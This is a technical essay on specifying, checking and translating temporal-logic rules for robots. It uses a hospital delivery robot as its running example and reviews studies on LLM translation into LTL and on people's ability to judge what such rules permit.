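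## What can people check and change once the task is written as a rule?

Once somebody has written the hospital rule, (¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver, people and programs can use it in five ways.

| Operation | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | the formula and the meaning of each proposition | a person who understands the logic or has an accurate translation |
| Test a recorded trajectory | the recording and the labelling function | a program |
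| Monitor the robot at work | live labels and the automaton | a program, once people have decided how it should respond to a breach |
| Verify a policy in a model | the policy and a model of the building | a program, if people have checked that the model fits the building |
| Edit the rule and learn again | a new formula, then planning or training | a person changes the formula, and a program does the rest |

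Only reading and editing require a person to understand the logic, so a misreading of *until* can spoil both.

### Testing, monitoring and verifying

A program tests a recording by running the rule's automaton on the recording's labels. For example, the run "corridor, ward, corridor, dispenser" fails. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes two ways to find the entries responsible for such a result. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of entries that guarantees the result whatever the other entries are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of entries that could be changed to reverse the result.

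This run fails because the robot was not disinfecting at the start, was in the ward at the next step, and was not disinfecting there either. Changing any one of these three entries would make the run pass. For example, the run would pass if the robot disinfected on arrival in the ward, but that would not satisfy the infection-control team.

A monitor runs the same automaton while the robot works. At each moment the rule is satisfied for good, broken for good, or still undecided. If the robot spends all day stuck in a lift, F deliver ("eventually deliver") remains undecided, because the robot could still deliver tomorrow. GF charger ("keep returning to the charger") always remains undecided, however long the monitor runs. A deadline on each delivery or return would let the monitor report a failure.

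A monitor that only watches reports a breach after the robot has entered the ward. To prevent the breach, the program has to check each action in advance and block those that would break the rule. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, mention an earlier system that does this. It translates safety constraints from ordinary language into LTL, experts check the formulas, and the system then enforces them. In the toy hospital, enforcement would stop a robot from driving into the ward undisinfected, but not from rolling in because the floor slopes.

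Verification can take the slope into account, which gives a probability of 0.98 that one delivery involves no breach. If the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, disinfects before each and faces the same risk every time, the chance of a day without a breach is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Verification is easy when the policy has only 97 product states. A neural policy that acts on camera images has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so engineers often test it in simulation instead. Suppose it completes 300 simulated deliveries without breaking the rule. A policy that failed 1% of the time would do this only about 5% of the time, so the test is good evidence that the failure rate in the simulator is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

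After an edit, the robot has to plan or train again, unless its policy takes formulas as input. The person who made the edit can check it without reading either formula, because a program can search for a run that only one of the two versions accepts, as Roy and Huang's learner does to choose its questions. If somebody replaces *until* with *weak until* in ¬ward U disinfect, the program can return a run in which the robot waits in the corridor forever, and a nurse can decide whether that should count as a breach.

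### What the rule leaves out

A readable rule doesn't make a neural policy readable. The formula describes what the policy was trained to do, but not how the network chooses between two corridors or why the robot pauses at a door. If the trained robot satisfies the rule in 92% of runs, the formula doesn't describe what it does in the other 8%.

Ordinary LTL also cannot express how often the robot satisfies the rule. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses formulas that include probabilities, so a designer could require a clean entry with a probability of at least 0.95. The paper's method infers these formulas from models of good and bad systems. It includes probabilities because a rule about single runs may not distinguish two systems that do the same things at different rates.

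The rule also leaves out preferences that people hold but didn't write down. The hospital rule permits the robot to beep while passing sleeping patients, or to block a doorway for an hour before delivering. Adding every such preference would make the formula harder to read.

### A correct rule with a wrong label

Suppose the hospital puts two recovery beds in cell c2 of the 25-cell grid, making that cell part of the ward. The robot recognises the ward by floor markers, but glare prevents its camera from reading the new marker. The robot then follows its usual route to the dispenser in c3 and on to the original ward in e1.

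| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | a1 | b1 | c1 | c2 | c3 | c2 | c1 | d1 | e1 |
| True labels | – | – | – | ward | disinfect | ward | – | – | ward, deliver |
| Sensor's labels | – | – | – | – | disinfect | – | – | – | ward, deliver |
| Automaton, true labels | start | start | start | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |
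| Automaton, sensor's labels | start | start | start | start | disinfected | disinfected | disinfected | disinfected | delivered |

The robot breaks the rule at move 3, beside two patients. A person reading the formula will find nothing wrong with it. The recording passes the test, the monitor reports success, and a model with the same labels gives a satisfaction probability of 1. More training wouldn't help, because the reward depends on the same labels, so training would still reinforce this route.

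No edit that uses only the existing three propositions can fix the problem. A run through c2 before the beds arrived would produce the same record as a run through it afterwards, so any formula that rejected one would reject the other.

Somebody has to compare the labels with what actually happened, and the explanations from the trace test can show which labels to check. The recording has 27 entries, three for each of nine moves, but the result depends on only six: no *ward* at moves 0 to 3, *disinfect* at move 4 and *deliver* at move 8. A nurse could check those six against a video and would find the error at move 3.

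A second sensor would also help. If each sensor misses the ward once in 20 visits and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 400 visits. But two cameras under the same lamp will not have independent errors, so a switch on the door would be a better backup.

### Changing rules in conversation

Editing a formula by hand is impractical for most nurses. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for users to make changes in ordinary English. Its example is a robot that goes shopping for a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one. One norm requires the robot to leave the shop with everything, and a stronger norm forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought.

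A user adds a norm with phrases such as "you must" or "you mustn't", and removes one with "you don't have to" or "you may". The program then works out which current norms the robot's past behaviour broke. The user can also ask "why" questions about that behaviour.

The word "suppose" lets the user try out a change before adopting it. The program plans again under the hypothetical norms, and the user can ask what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken. In one example, the user supposes that the robot doesn't have to leave with everything. The robot replies that it would have left the shop, and doesn't mention buying anything. A user who only wanted to excuse it from buying *both* items would learn that the change goes too far. A satisfied user can say "make it so" to adopt the new norms, though this doesn't make the robot carry out the hypothetical plan.

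This is a useful way to validate an edit, because the user can judge the consequences instead of the formula. But the program's language only covers norms that apply a single temporal operator, "always" or "eventually", to a combination of simple facts. It has no *until*, so a nurse could not use it to state the disinfection requirement. The planner can handle a wider range of norms.

New norms also take priority over old ones. In one example, a nurse tells the hospital robot to disinfect and later adds that it must deliver the medicine. If the dispenser were empty, the robot would choose delivery. In another example from the paper, the user tells the shopping robot that it must not leave the shop. The robot says "Okay" without pointing out that this conflicts with its existing norm to leave with everything. To remove a norm, a user has to specify it exactly.

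To guard against malicious users, Kasenberg and colleagues also suggest that only trusted people should be able to remove norms and that some moral norms should be impossible to remove. A hospital would need this protection before letting a visitor tell a robot "you may enter the ward". The paper demonstrates the system with sample conversations, so it provides no evidence about how often real users get the change they want.

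### Formulas that describe a difference

After an edit or a software update, people may want to know what changed in the robot's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) infer formulas that one set of plans satisfies and another does not. A formula's accuracy is the share of all plans it puts in the correct set.

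The program BayesLTL builds formulas from seven templates, such as "p always holds" and "if p occurs, q follows". It can join several clauses from the same template, but each extra clause lowers the formula's prior probability. It allows for a few plans being in the wrong set, and it draws 2,000 samples to find the most probable formulas.

Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL on six standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing vehicles, with 20 plans in each of the two sets. Average accuracy was between 94% and 100%, and each search took less than five seconds. An earlier program that looks for one exact, shortest formula often found nothing within five minutes. BayesLTL also tolerated errors. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the plans between the two sets, the formulas it found were still over 90% accurate on the original sets.

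In a harder test, an expert divided 24 simulated air-combat missions into 16 good and 8 bad ones. BayesLTL found ten formulas that each misclassified one mission, an accuracy of 96%. One required that losses stay below 25% and that the strike aircraft never come under fire. But the expert's own criterion joined clauses from different templates, so BayesLTL could not have found it. The hospital rule also joins clauses from different templates, one *until* clause and one *eventually* clause.

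The program can also return too many formulas. On the largest version of one planning problem, it returned more than 100 on average. They all separated the plans well, but a person still had to choose the informative ones. A later paper, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), also objects that the method doesn't explain how to generate the two sets of plans or how to use the formulas to answer a user's particular question.

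Differences in frequency are especially hard to describe this way. Suppose a worn wheel lowers the hospital robot's rate of clean entries from 98% to 80%, and there are 50 recordings from before the wear and 50 from after. The formula for a clean entry accepts 49 of the earlier recordings but rejects only 10 of the later ones, so its accuracy is 59%. A probabilistic formula that requires at least 90% clean entries would completely separate the worn robot from the unworn one, but it needs a model of how the robot behaves in each condition, not just individual runs.

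### Translating ordinary language into logic

A nurse who can't write LTL can still state a rule if a program translates it. The oldest approach is structured English, where the user picks from a limited set of sentence patterns. Tumova and colleagues give the example of LTLMoP, a 2010 toolkit for robot missions. If each pattern has a fixed formula, the program always translates that pattern the same way, but a user can still pick one without realising what it requires.

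Language models accept freely worded instructions, such as "Stay out of the recovery room until you've used the gel," but they can make errors at several points.

| Stage | What should happen | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | find the basic facts: "in the recovery room" (p) and "used the gel" (q) | missing one of them |
| Translation | produce ¬p U q | producing F q, which allows the robot to use the gel afterwards |
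| Grounding | match p to *ward* and q to *disinfect* | matching p to the waiting room |
| Execution | carry out a plan that satisfies the rule | rolling through the ward door |

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, point out that translation systems often reported accuracies above 90% on earlier benchmarks, but typically for formulas that still contained placeholders such as p and q. Their new benchmark has thousands of instructions for a warehouse, a rescue mission and traffic lights, and it separates lifting, translation and grounding. In the warehouse, for example, a system has to recognise that "long chair" means *bench* and that "glass for alcoholic beverage" means *wine_glass*.

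Existing systems were reliable at lifting and translation, but their accuracy fell severely when the tests required grounding. In a hospital, a robot that perfectly obeys a well-formed formula won't protect patients if the formula refers to the waiting room instead of the room the rule was meant for. The benchmark's sentences come from templates, and some are worded in ways nobody would use, so real requests could produce different errors.

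Each instruction in the benchmark also comes with a run that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it. A program can use these to check its own translations, but two runs are a weak test. For example, a reasonable pair for the gel instruction would be "corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward" and "corridor, ward". The wrong translation, F disinfect, would pass because it accepts the first and rejects the second.

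### Translation with a statistical guarantee

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how often the translation should be correct. The program builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it sends a language model the same question several times and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. In one example, five queries for the next proposition return "red box" twice, "red package" once, "green bottle" once and one invalid answer. The program discards the invalid answer and counts "red package" as "red box", which gives "red box" 75% and "green bottle" 25%.

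These frequencies aren't reliable probabilities, so the program calibrates them on D tasks with known formulas. For each task, it finds the lowest frequency that the correct answer received at any step from either of two language models, and subtracts it from 1 to get an error score. For a target accuracy of 1 − α, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number

⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the program keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q.

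With 19 calibration tasks and a target of 90%, the program takes the 18th score. If that score is 0.7, it keeps answers with a frequency of at least 30%, which leaves only "red box". A score of 0.8 would lower the threshold to 20% and keep "green bottle" as well. The program would then consult the second language model and keep only answers acceptable to both. If more than one remained, it would ask the user. (The calibration numbers are illustrative.)

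Sundarsingh and colleagues report translation accuracies of up to 99% and user intervention rates as low as 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second language model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and users choose correctly when asked. Calibrating on daytime deliveries would therefore not guarantee accuracy for emergency instructions, although the method also performed well in tests with instructions from a different distribution. Users also need some understanding of the logic to choose correctly between *until* and *eventually*.

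The guarantee is also an average over all instructions. If 20 of every 1,000 instructions are safety prohibitions, the program could mistranslate half of them and still be 99% accurate overall. A hospital would need a separate calibration for prohibitions, with at least 99 examples for a 99% target. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores.

"Correct" also depends on the formulas that people accept as correct. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the paper gives

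F(p_red_box ∧ F(storage ∧ pd)),

where p_red_box means that the robot has picked up the red box, and pd means that it has put down whatever it was carrying. A robot could pick up the red box, leave it in the hall, and then put a blue box in storage. That plan satisfies the formula but not the instruction.

Finally, the guarantee covers only translation. If translation is right 99% of the time, the robot finds the right objects 90% of the time and it executes its plan correctly 95% of the time, all three go right in about 85% of tasks, assuming independent errors. (These rates are illustrative.)

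### Inspecting the translation and the objects

Quartey and colleagues built LIMP, a system that lets users inspect both the translation and the objects it refers to. A language model first produces an ordinary LTL formula, then a more detailed one with the robot's skills and descriptions of the objects, such as "the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy". LIMP lists these descriptions and turns the steps of the task back into English using fixed substitutions. If the user objects, the language model tries again.

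A vision model then looks for the objects in images of the building, and the program uses their positions to choose between similar ones. The user can inspect the resulting 3D map. Finally, a planner finds a route through the subgoals.

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, without letting users correct the translations. They compared it with a language model that planned directly and one that wrote code. All three used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The table covers four of the five groups of instructions.

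| Instructions | LIMP: right sequence of subgoals | LIMP: successful plan | Direct planner: successful plan | Code writer: successful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrasing (25) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex language (25) | 80% | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order (37) | 76% | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions (39) | 92% | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP was much better at instructions with complicated temporal requirements, but the direct planner did better on complex language. In the last group, LIMP found the right sequence for 36 of the 39 instructions but produced only 31 successful plans, so at least five instructions failed for some reason other than the sequence. These figures measure only plans, so they don't include failures such as dropping an object.

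Quartey and colleagues found that most grounding errors came from misclassified objects. Users can see such a mistake on the map, but LIMP gives them no interactive way to correct it. Spatial descriptions can go wrong even when the vision model works perfectly, because LIMP interprets "left of" and "in front of" from the origin of the map, not from where the user is standing. If a nurse faces the other way and asks for the cabinet to the left of the bed, the robot may go to the one on her right.

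The paper's main example shows how easily people can miss a translation error too. The instruction is to bring the toy to the whiteboard and "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". The formula has the form

F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))),

where C means being near the whiteboard and D means being near the other robot. It requires the robot to keep away from the other robot only at one moment, when it is at the whiteboard. On the way there, it could pass right beside the other robot without breaking the rule. An English version that lists "near the whiteboard and not near the robot" as a subgoal sounds right, so a user would probably approve it.

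LIMP can plan only for rules that a finite run can satisfy, which excludes the repaired hospital rule. It also assumes that nothing moves after the robot has mapped the building. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes two systems that address related problems. REALM updates the map with the predicted results of each planned action, so the next instruction starts from the new arrangement. PACTS trains skills to predict which facts will become true as the robot acts, which lets a planner follow the robot's progress and change the plan.

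Quartey stresses that PACTS predicts the facts it reports and does not measure them independently. If the hospital robot used such a prediction for *deliver*, its record could show a completed delivery while the medicine was still in its gripper. A weight sensor on the patient's tray would be a better source for that label.

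## Can people tell what a temporal-logic rule allows?

When a person approves a rule, whether a hand-written formula or LIMP's list of subgoals, safety depends on that person noticing if the rule permits something nobody wants. Many researchers assume people can do this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a database for work from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of these cited social-science research, but none included an experiment in which anyone except the authors interpreted a formula.

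By "interpretable", Siu and colleagues suggest, researchers seem to mean that the symbols and numbers in a formula have meanings and that the formula is not too long. One of their examples, which a program had learned from data, has the form (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), where

- A is G[470,491](z < 1.69),
- B is G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31),
- C is F[473,491](y < 10.54).

A patient reader can put this rule into words. If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. But the reader still doesn't know which paths the rule permits, or whether any of them ends in a collision.

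### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues tested this harder skill. They recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. The participants learned the STL symbols, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each case showed a starting position and a rule for the blue team, with three possible answers:

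- The rule is valid, because every path that satisfies it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no path can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some path satisfies it but loses.

Suppose that blue starts at home, there are no red players, and the rule is

F[0,10] flag ∧ F[0,20] home.

In this illustrative example, blue satisfies the rule and wins by fetching the flag and returning within 20 steps. But blue can also satisfy the rule and lose by fetching the flag and never returning, because blue starts at home and so meets the second half of the rule at step 0. The rule should have been F[0,10](flag ∧ F[0,10] home), which requires blue to be at home *after* reaching the flag.

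On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the dangerous error of approving faulty rules. They misjudged rules that allowed blue to lose more than half the time, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. In the example above, that would lead them to approve the faulty rule.

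Unfamiliar notation doesn't seem to be the main problem. In each case, participants saw the rule as a formula, as indented English with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. They generally preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the rule, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, significantly affected their accuracy.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, but no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A supervisor therefore couldn't use a reader's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

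Some participants were more skilled than others. If they had all been equally good, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points over 30 questions, less than half of what Siu and colleagues observed. Familiarity with formal methods explains a little of this variation, as its correlation with the score was 0.28.

### Making people show their work

If people approve a rule after imagining one good path, making them work through several might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this in an experiment they presented at NeurIPS 2024. They used a similar game, in which blue must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

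A control group answered directly, while the other two groups first had to draw paths on the grid. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three winning paths that satisfied it, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one losing path that satisfied it. In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rule, while the other group got no feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
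|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. These figures exclude four people who did the task while thinking aloud and eight who gave up, for example by spending less than a minute per question. That leaves 43 people, although the reported statistical tests imply 45.

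With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. I roughly calculated a 95% confidence interval for the effect of drawing with feedback from the reported averages and spreads. It runs from 6 points worse than the control group to 16 points better, which rules out a very large improvement from a single session but not a moderate one.

The drawings help explain why the exercise had so little effect. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths didn't satisfy the rule, although participants were told to draw only paths that did. People who judged a valid rule correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it, but for invalid rules, the people who answered *incorrectly* were more likely to have done so. This makes sense because someone who wrongly approves a rule can easily draw three winning paths that satisfy it, but those paths don't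 show whether the rule also allows losing ones. Some people who correctly rejected a rule did so for the wrong reason, since they drew a losing path that the rule already prohibited.

One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught, looking for a way it could be caught without breaking the rule, and then checking whether it could also fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues don't report how well this person scored.

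### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

People scored 20 points higher in the second experiment than in the first, but a large part of that gap could come from the number of answers offered. The first experiment offered three answers and the second two, so guessing would give 33% in one and 50% in the other. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly, they knew it about 18% of the time in the first experiment and 30% in the second. That assumption is too simple, since participants in the first experiment favoured "valid".

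The third answer also made the scoring stricter. Someone who recognised that a rule was invalid but gave the wrong reason scored nothing in the first experiment, though they would have been marked correct in the second.

The two experiments also can't be compared directly because the second used longer rules, of 43 to 97 symbols, and left out people who had given up. It found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the first experiment's strong bias towards approval didn't clearly reappear.

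### Misreading a single formula

Hurley and colleagues' participants had trouble even though the rules used only *always* and *eventually*, not *until*. With a fuller set of operators, people make mistakes before they even start to imagine paths. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these mistakes after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

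The researchers first collected common mistakes from a class of 90 students, then tested three other groups for the same mistakes. The table shows how often each group's answers were wrong.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because each researcher answered fewer questions and some of the wording had improved by then. But in every group, people made more errors writing formulas than reading them.

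Besides the people who read *until* as *weak until*, some add a requirement. In p U q, they think that p has to become false when q becomes true. Suppose that a robot must keep its warning light on until it reaches the charger:

light U charger.

| Run | Actual meaning | Weak misreading | "Light must go off" misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on all the way, off at the charger | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
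| Light on all the way and while charging | satisfied | satisfied | broken |
| Light on for ever, never reaches the charger | broken | satisfied | broken |

In everyday English, "keep your light on until you get home" suggests switching it off at home. An engineer who reads the formula this way will expect the robot to switch its light off, then find it still on in a sleeping patient's room. When translating formulas into English, the class of 57 misread "until" this way in 15 answers, the group of 11 in five and the researchers in one.

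Other errors matter even more when people write rules. The most common was to leave out an *always*. For example, call → F answer applies only to a call at the very first step, and the robot may ignore all later calls. A subtler error concerns things that should happen exactly once. If *dose* is true whenever the robot hands over a dose, a natural attempt is

F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose),

which people read as "at some point the robot gives a dose, and after that it never gives another". The formula is true of a robot that gives five doses and then stops, because the fifth dose meets the condition. The correct version adds the condition to every dose: F dose ∧ G(dose → X G ¬dose). Greenman and colleagues saw the faulty pattern, in a question about a red light, from two formal-methods researchers, twelve students in the class of 57 and three in the group of 11. They also found the same assumption in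 a published robotics paper.

These participants had no software to show them runs that their formulas allowed, and all the students took the same course at one university. Such software might have helped catch some of the errors, but only if someone had looked at a run that exposed them.

### Better results with menus and layers

Two later studies are more encouraging. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of an AI driver on a simulated highway. The user chooses from drop-down menus to set a starting situation, a final situation and a constraint on what happens in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and stay behind a car throughout. The program turns these choices into an LTL formula over finite runs, which the user never sees. It then builds the formula's automaton and plays clips that match.

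Forty people took part online, and two who finished unusually fast were excluded. After about ten minutes of training, with quizzes they had to pass, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each involved matching a query to a clip, a description to a query, or a query to a description, with four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did better than that on all six questions, and about 90% of them answered correctly on four.

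About 90% of the wrong answers had one of two causes. Some people confused positions, such as being behind a car and having a car behind them. Others misunderstood or ignored the constraint on the middle of the clip. That constraint is the part of a query most like a temporal-logic rule, since the start and end each describe a single moment.

In a second study, 13 graduate students had to identify the event that triggered a faulty driver to try to hit other cars. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments it rates as important. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. These groups are too small to show that ASQ-IT produces better answers. Before investigating the driver, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had listed the correct trigger among their guesses, but three of them later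 abandoned it. They complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to test their ideas.

The other encouraging study concerns layered formulas. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a long rule into levels. Suppose that a robot arm has to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The top formula only gives the order of three jobs:

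F(job₁ ∧ F(job₂ ∧ F job₃)).

Each job then has its own short formula. For example, job₁ is F(pick up the circle ∧ F put it in place). An ordinary formula for this task has to set the order with a series of *until* clauses, such as not picking up the star until the circle is in place.

Luo and Liu asked 25 people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to choose which of four English descriptions matched a formula. Participants were correct 86.3% of the time with layered formulas, taking 47 seconds on average, and 65.0% of the time with ordinary ones, taking 78 seconds. They rated the layered version clearer in 73% of comparisons.

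Both accuracy figures are probably too high for this kind of reader, because Luo and Liu excluded five of the 25 participants for scoring badly on these same questions. If those five had only guessed, including them would lower the figures to about 74% and 57%, which is still a large gap. A more serious problem is that the paired formulas were not logically equivalent, as Luo and Liu acknowledge, so some of the advantage may come from differences in what the formulas required rather than from the layers.

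### Recognising a rule is easier than ruling out every bad run

The accuracy figures vary widely partly because the participants had to do different things.

| Task | People | By guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a menu query to a clip or description | 38 online recruits | 25% | about 90% on four of six questions |
| Match a layered formula to a description | 20 with a technical background | 25% | 86% |
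| Match an ordinary formula to a description | the same 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Translate a formula into English | 57 students, 29 researchers | near zero | 77%, 85% |
| Say whether a rule guarantees a win, three answers | 62 adults | 33% | 45% |
| Say whether a rule guarantees a win, two answers | about 45 adults | 50% | 65% |

To recognise a rule, a person only needs to notice what separates the right description from the other options. For example, someone could correctly match the hospital rule, (¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver, to "disinfect before entering the ward, and deliver the medicine" just by seeing that the other three descriptions mention a different room.

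Querying requires a person to think of something worth looking for, but the program does the searching, and one matching clip answers the question. However, the clips show what a particular robot did, not what its rule permits. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence. If a robot enters the ward undisinfected in 2% of its runs, a library of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no such entry.

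Judging whether a rule is safe means considering every run that satisfies it. A robot with five choices at each of 30 steps has about 10²¹ possible sequences of actions, so a person can't check them one by one and has to reason about what the rule leaves open. The nurse who matched the hospital rule to the right description might easily miss that it covers only the first disinfection. A matching test wouldn't reveal her mistake, because the description she chose has the same gap.

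For the same reason, ASQ-IT's success doesn't contradict the capture-the-flag experiments. Menus can help people ask about behaviour, and layers may help them see what a rule is about, but neither study tested whether participants could tell if a rule permitted something bad.

### Do grid games and novices understate real use?

A hospital engineer who works with these rules every day would probably do better than a volunteer who learned the symbols half an hour ago. Siu and colleagues accept this and decline to apply their figures to real robots. They also describe older research on Z, another formal language, which found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

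The evidence on experts is thin. The first experiment had 13 participants who knew formal methods well, and the second had only seven and found no significant effect of familiarity. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer errors than students but still got more than a quarter of their own formulas wrong. Specialists can also overlook mistakes in finished papers. The preprint by Hurley and colleagues swaps the two halves of *until* in its definition, and Amitai and colleagues give reversed answers in an example of *always*. These are probably slips in writing, not misunderstandings.

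The games also made the task easier than it would be in a hospital. The red players stood still, and a sentence or two could explain what counted as winning, but infection control has no such short definition. A nurse's knowledge of how things go wrong on a ward should help her imagine bad runs, but it may also mislead her. In the research on Z, people tended to fall back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. A nurse who knows that staff disinfect before every visit may read that into a rule that doesn't require it.

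Invalid rules may also be rarer in real use. Half the rules in the first experiment were invalid, but most of the rules a hospital reviews might be valid. If 95 out of 100 were valid, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time and miss all five invalid rules. High accuracy could therefore hide the bias that Siu and colleagues found, so a hospital would need to measure how many of the invalid rules its reviewers catch.

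The objection is a good reason not to quote 45% or 65% as the accuracy of a trained reviewer, but it isn't evidence that trained reviewers are reliable. The two experiments are also not fully independent, because they came from the same laboratory and drew on the same pool of volunteers, and Siu took part in both.

### Showing people the edge cases

People are poor at finding bad runs themselves, so a program could look for them. Hurley and colleagues propose using robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies an STL rule. The program would generate varied runs that only just satisfy the rule, and a person would judge whether they were acceptable. Hurley and colleagues have not tested this.

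It should work well for rules about distances. The earlier rule about approaching a patient has limits of 0.5 and 0.8 metres, so the program might show one run in which the robot stops at 0.51 metres and another in which it stops at 0.79. Both runs have a robustness of 0.01. A nurse could see, without reading the formula, that the first would frighten some patients and that the second would leave the tray out of reach for others.

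Searching for narrow margins works less well for the disinfection rule, because the robustness of its STL version depends only on the first 300 seconds. A robot that disinfects properly on Monday and enters undisinfected on Tuesday gets the same score as one that disinfects before every visit, so the search is no more likely to select the run with the Tuesday failure. Low robustness reveals problems near a rule's thresholds, not problems in behaviour the rule doesn't measure.

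A varied set of runs might include the Tuesday entry by luck. It would be more direct to let the nurse describe what worries her, using menus like those in ASQ-IT, and have the program search everything the rule permits instead of a library of recordings, although she would have to think of the danger first. Amitai and colleagues mention an earlier method that finds unusual runs from a user's specification, but say it takes considerable manual work and doesn't scale well.

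Siu and colleagues also suggest that, instead of asking whether one rule is valid, a program could show several and have people pick the valid one. This might reduce the bias towards approval, because people could no longer just answer "yes". If the program showed the nurse the original hospital rule beside the repaired one, along with a run that only the original permits, the nurse would have to decide about the Tuesday entry.

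Any such display could also give false reassurance. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people could draw three winning paths and then approve a rule that allowed a losing one. A nurse who sees five harmless edge cases might likewise approve a rule that allows a dangerous one. In the grid game, a program could prevent this by checking every path against the definition of winning. But nobody has written a complete definition of acceptable behaviour in a hospital, so the program can't check whether the runs it left out include a dangerous one.

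## Do explanations drawn from rules make people trust a robot, and should they?

A nurse who can't work out everything a rule permits can still ask the robot why it did something. If the robot chose its actions by comparing them against its rules, a program can use the same comparison to answer her. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues built such a program for the shopping robot that can afford only one of two items, and asked people to rate its answers (*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, 2019).

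### How the shopping robot answers "why"

Nothing physically prevents the robot from taking both the glasses and the watch without paying. Its two rules apply to each object o:

- G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave while holding o without having bought it.
- F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave while holding o.

The violation cost in this system counts objects instead of time steps. Each stolen item adds 1 to the cost of the rule against theft, and each item left behind adds 1 to the cost of the shopping rule. The rule against theft has higher priority, so the robot first minimises the number of stolen items and uses the number of items left behind only to break ties.

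| Course of action | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Take both, pay for the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Take both, pay for neither | 2 | 0 |

Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and in the example the robot buys the glasses.

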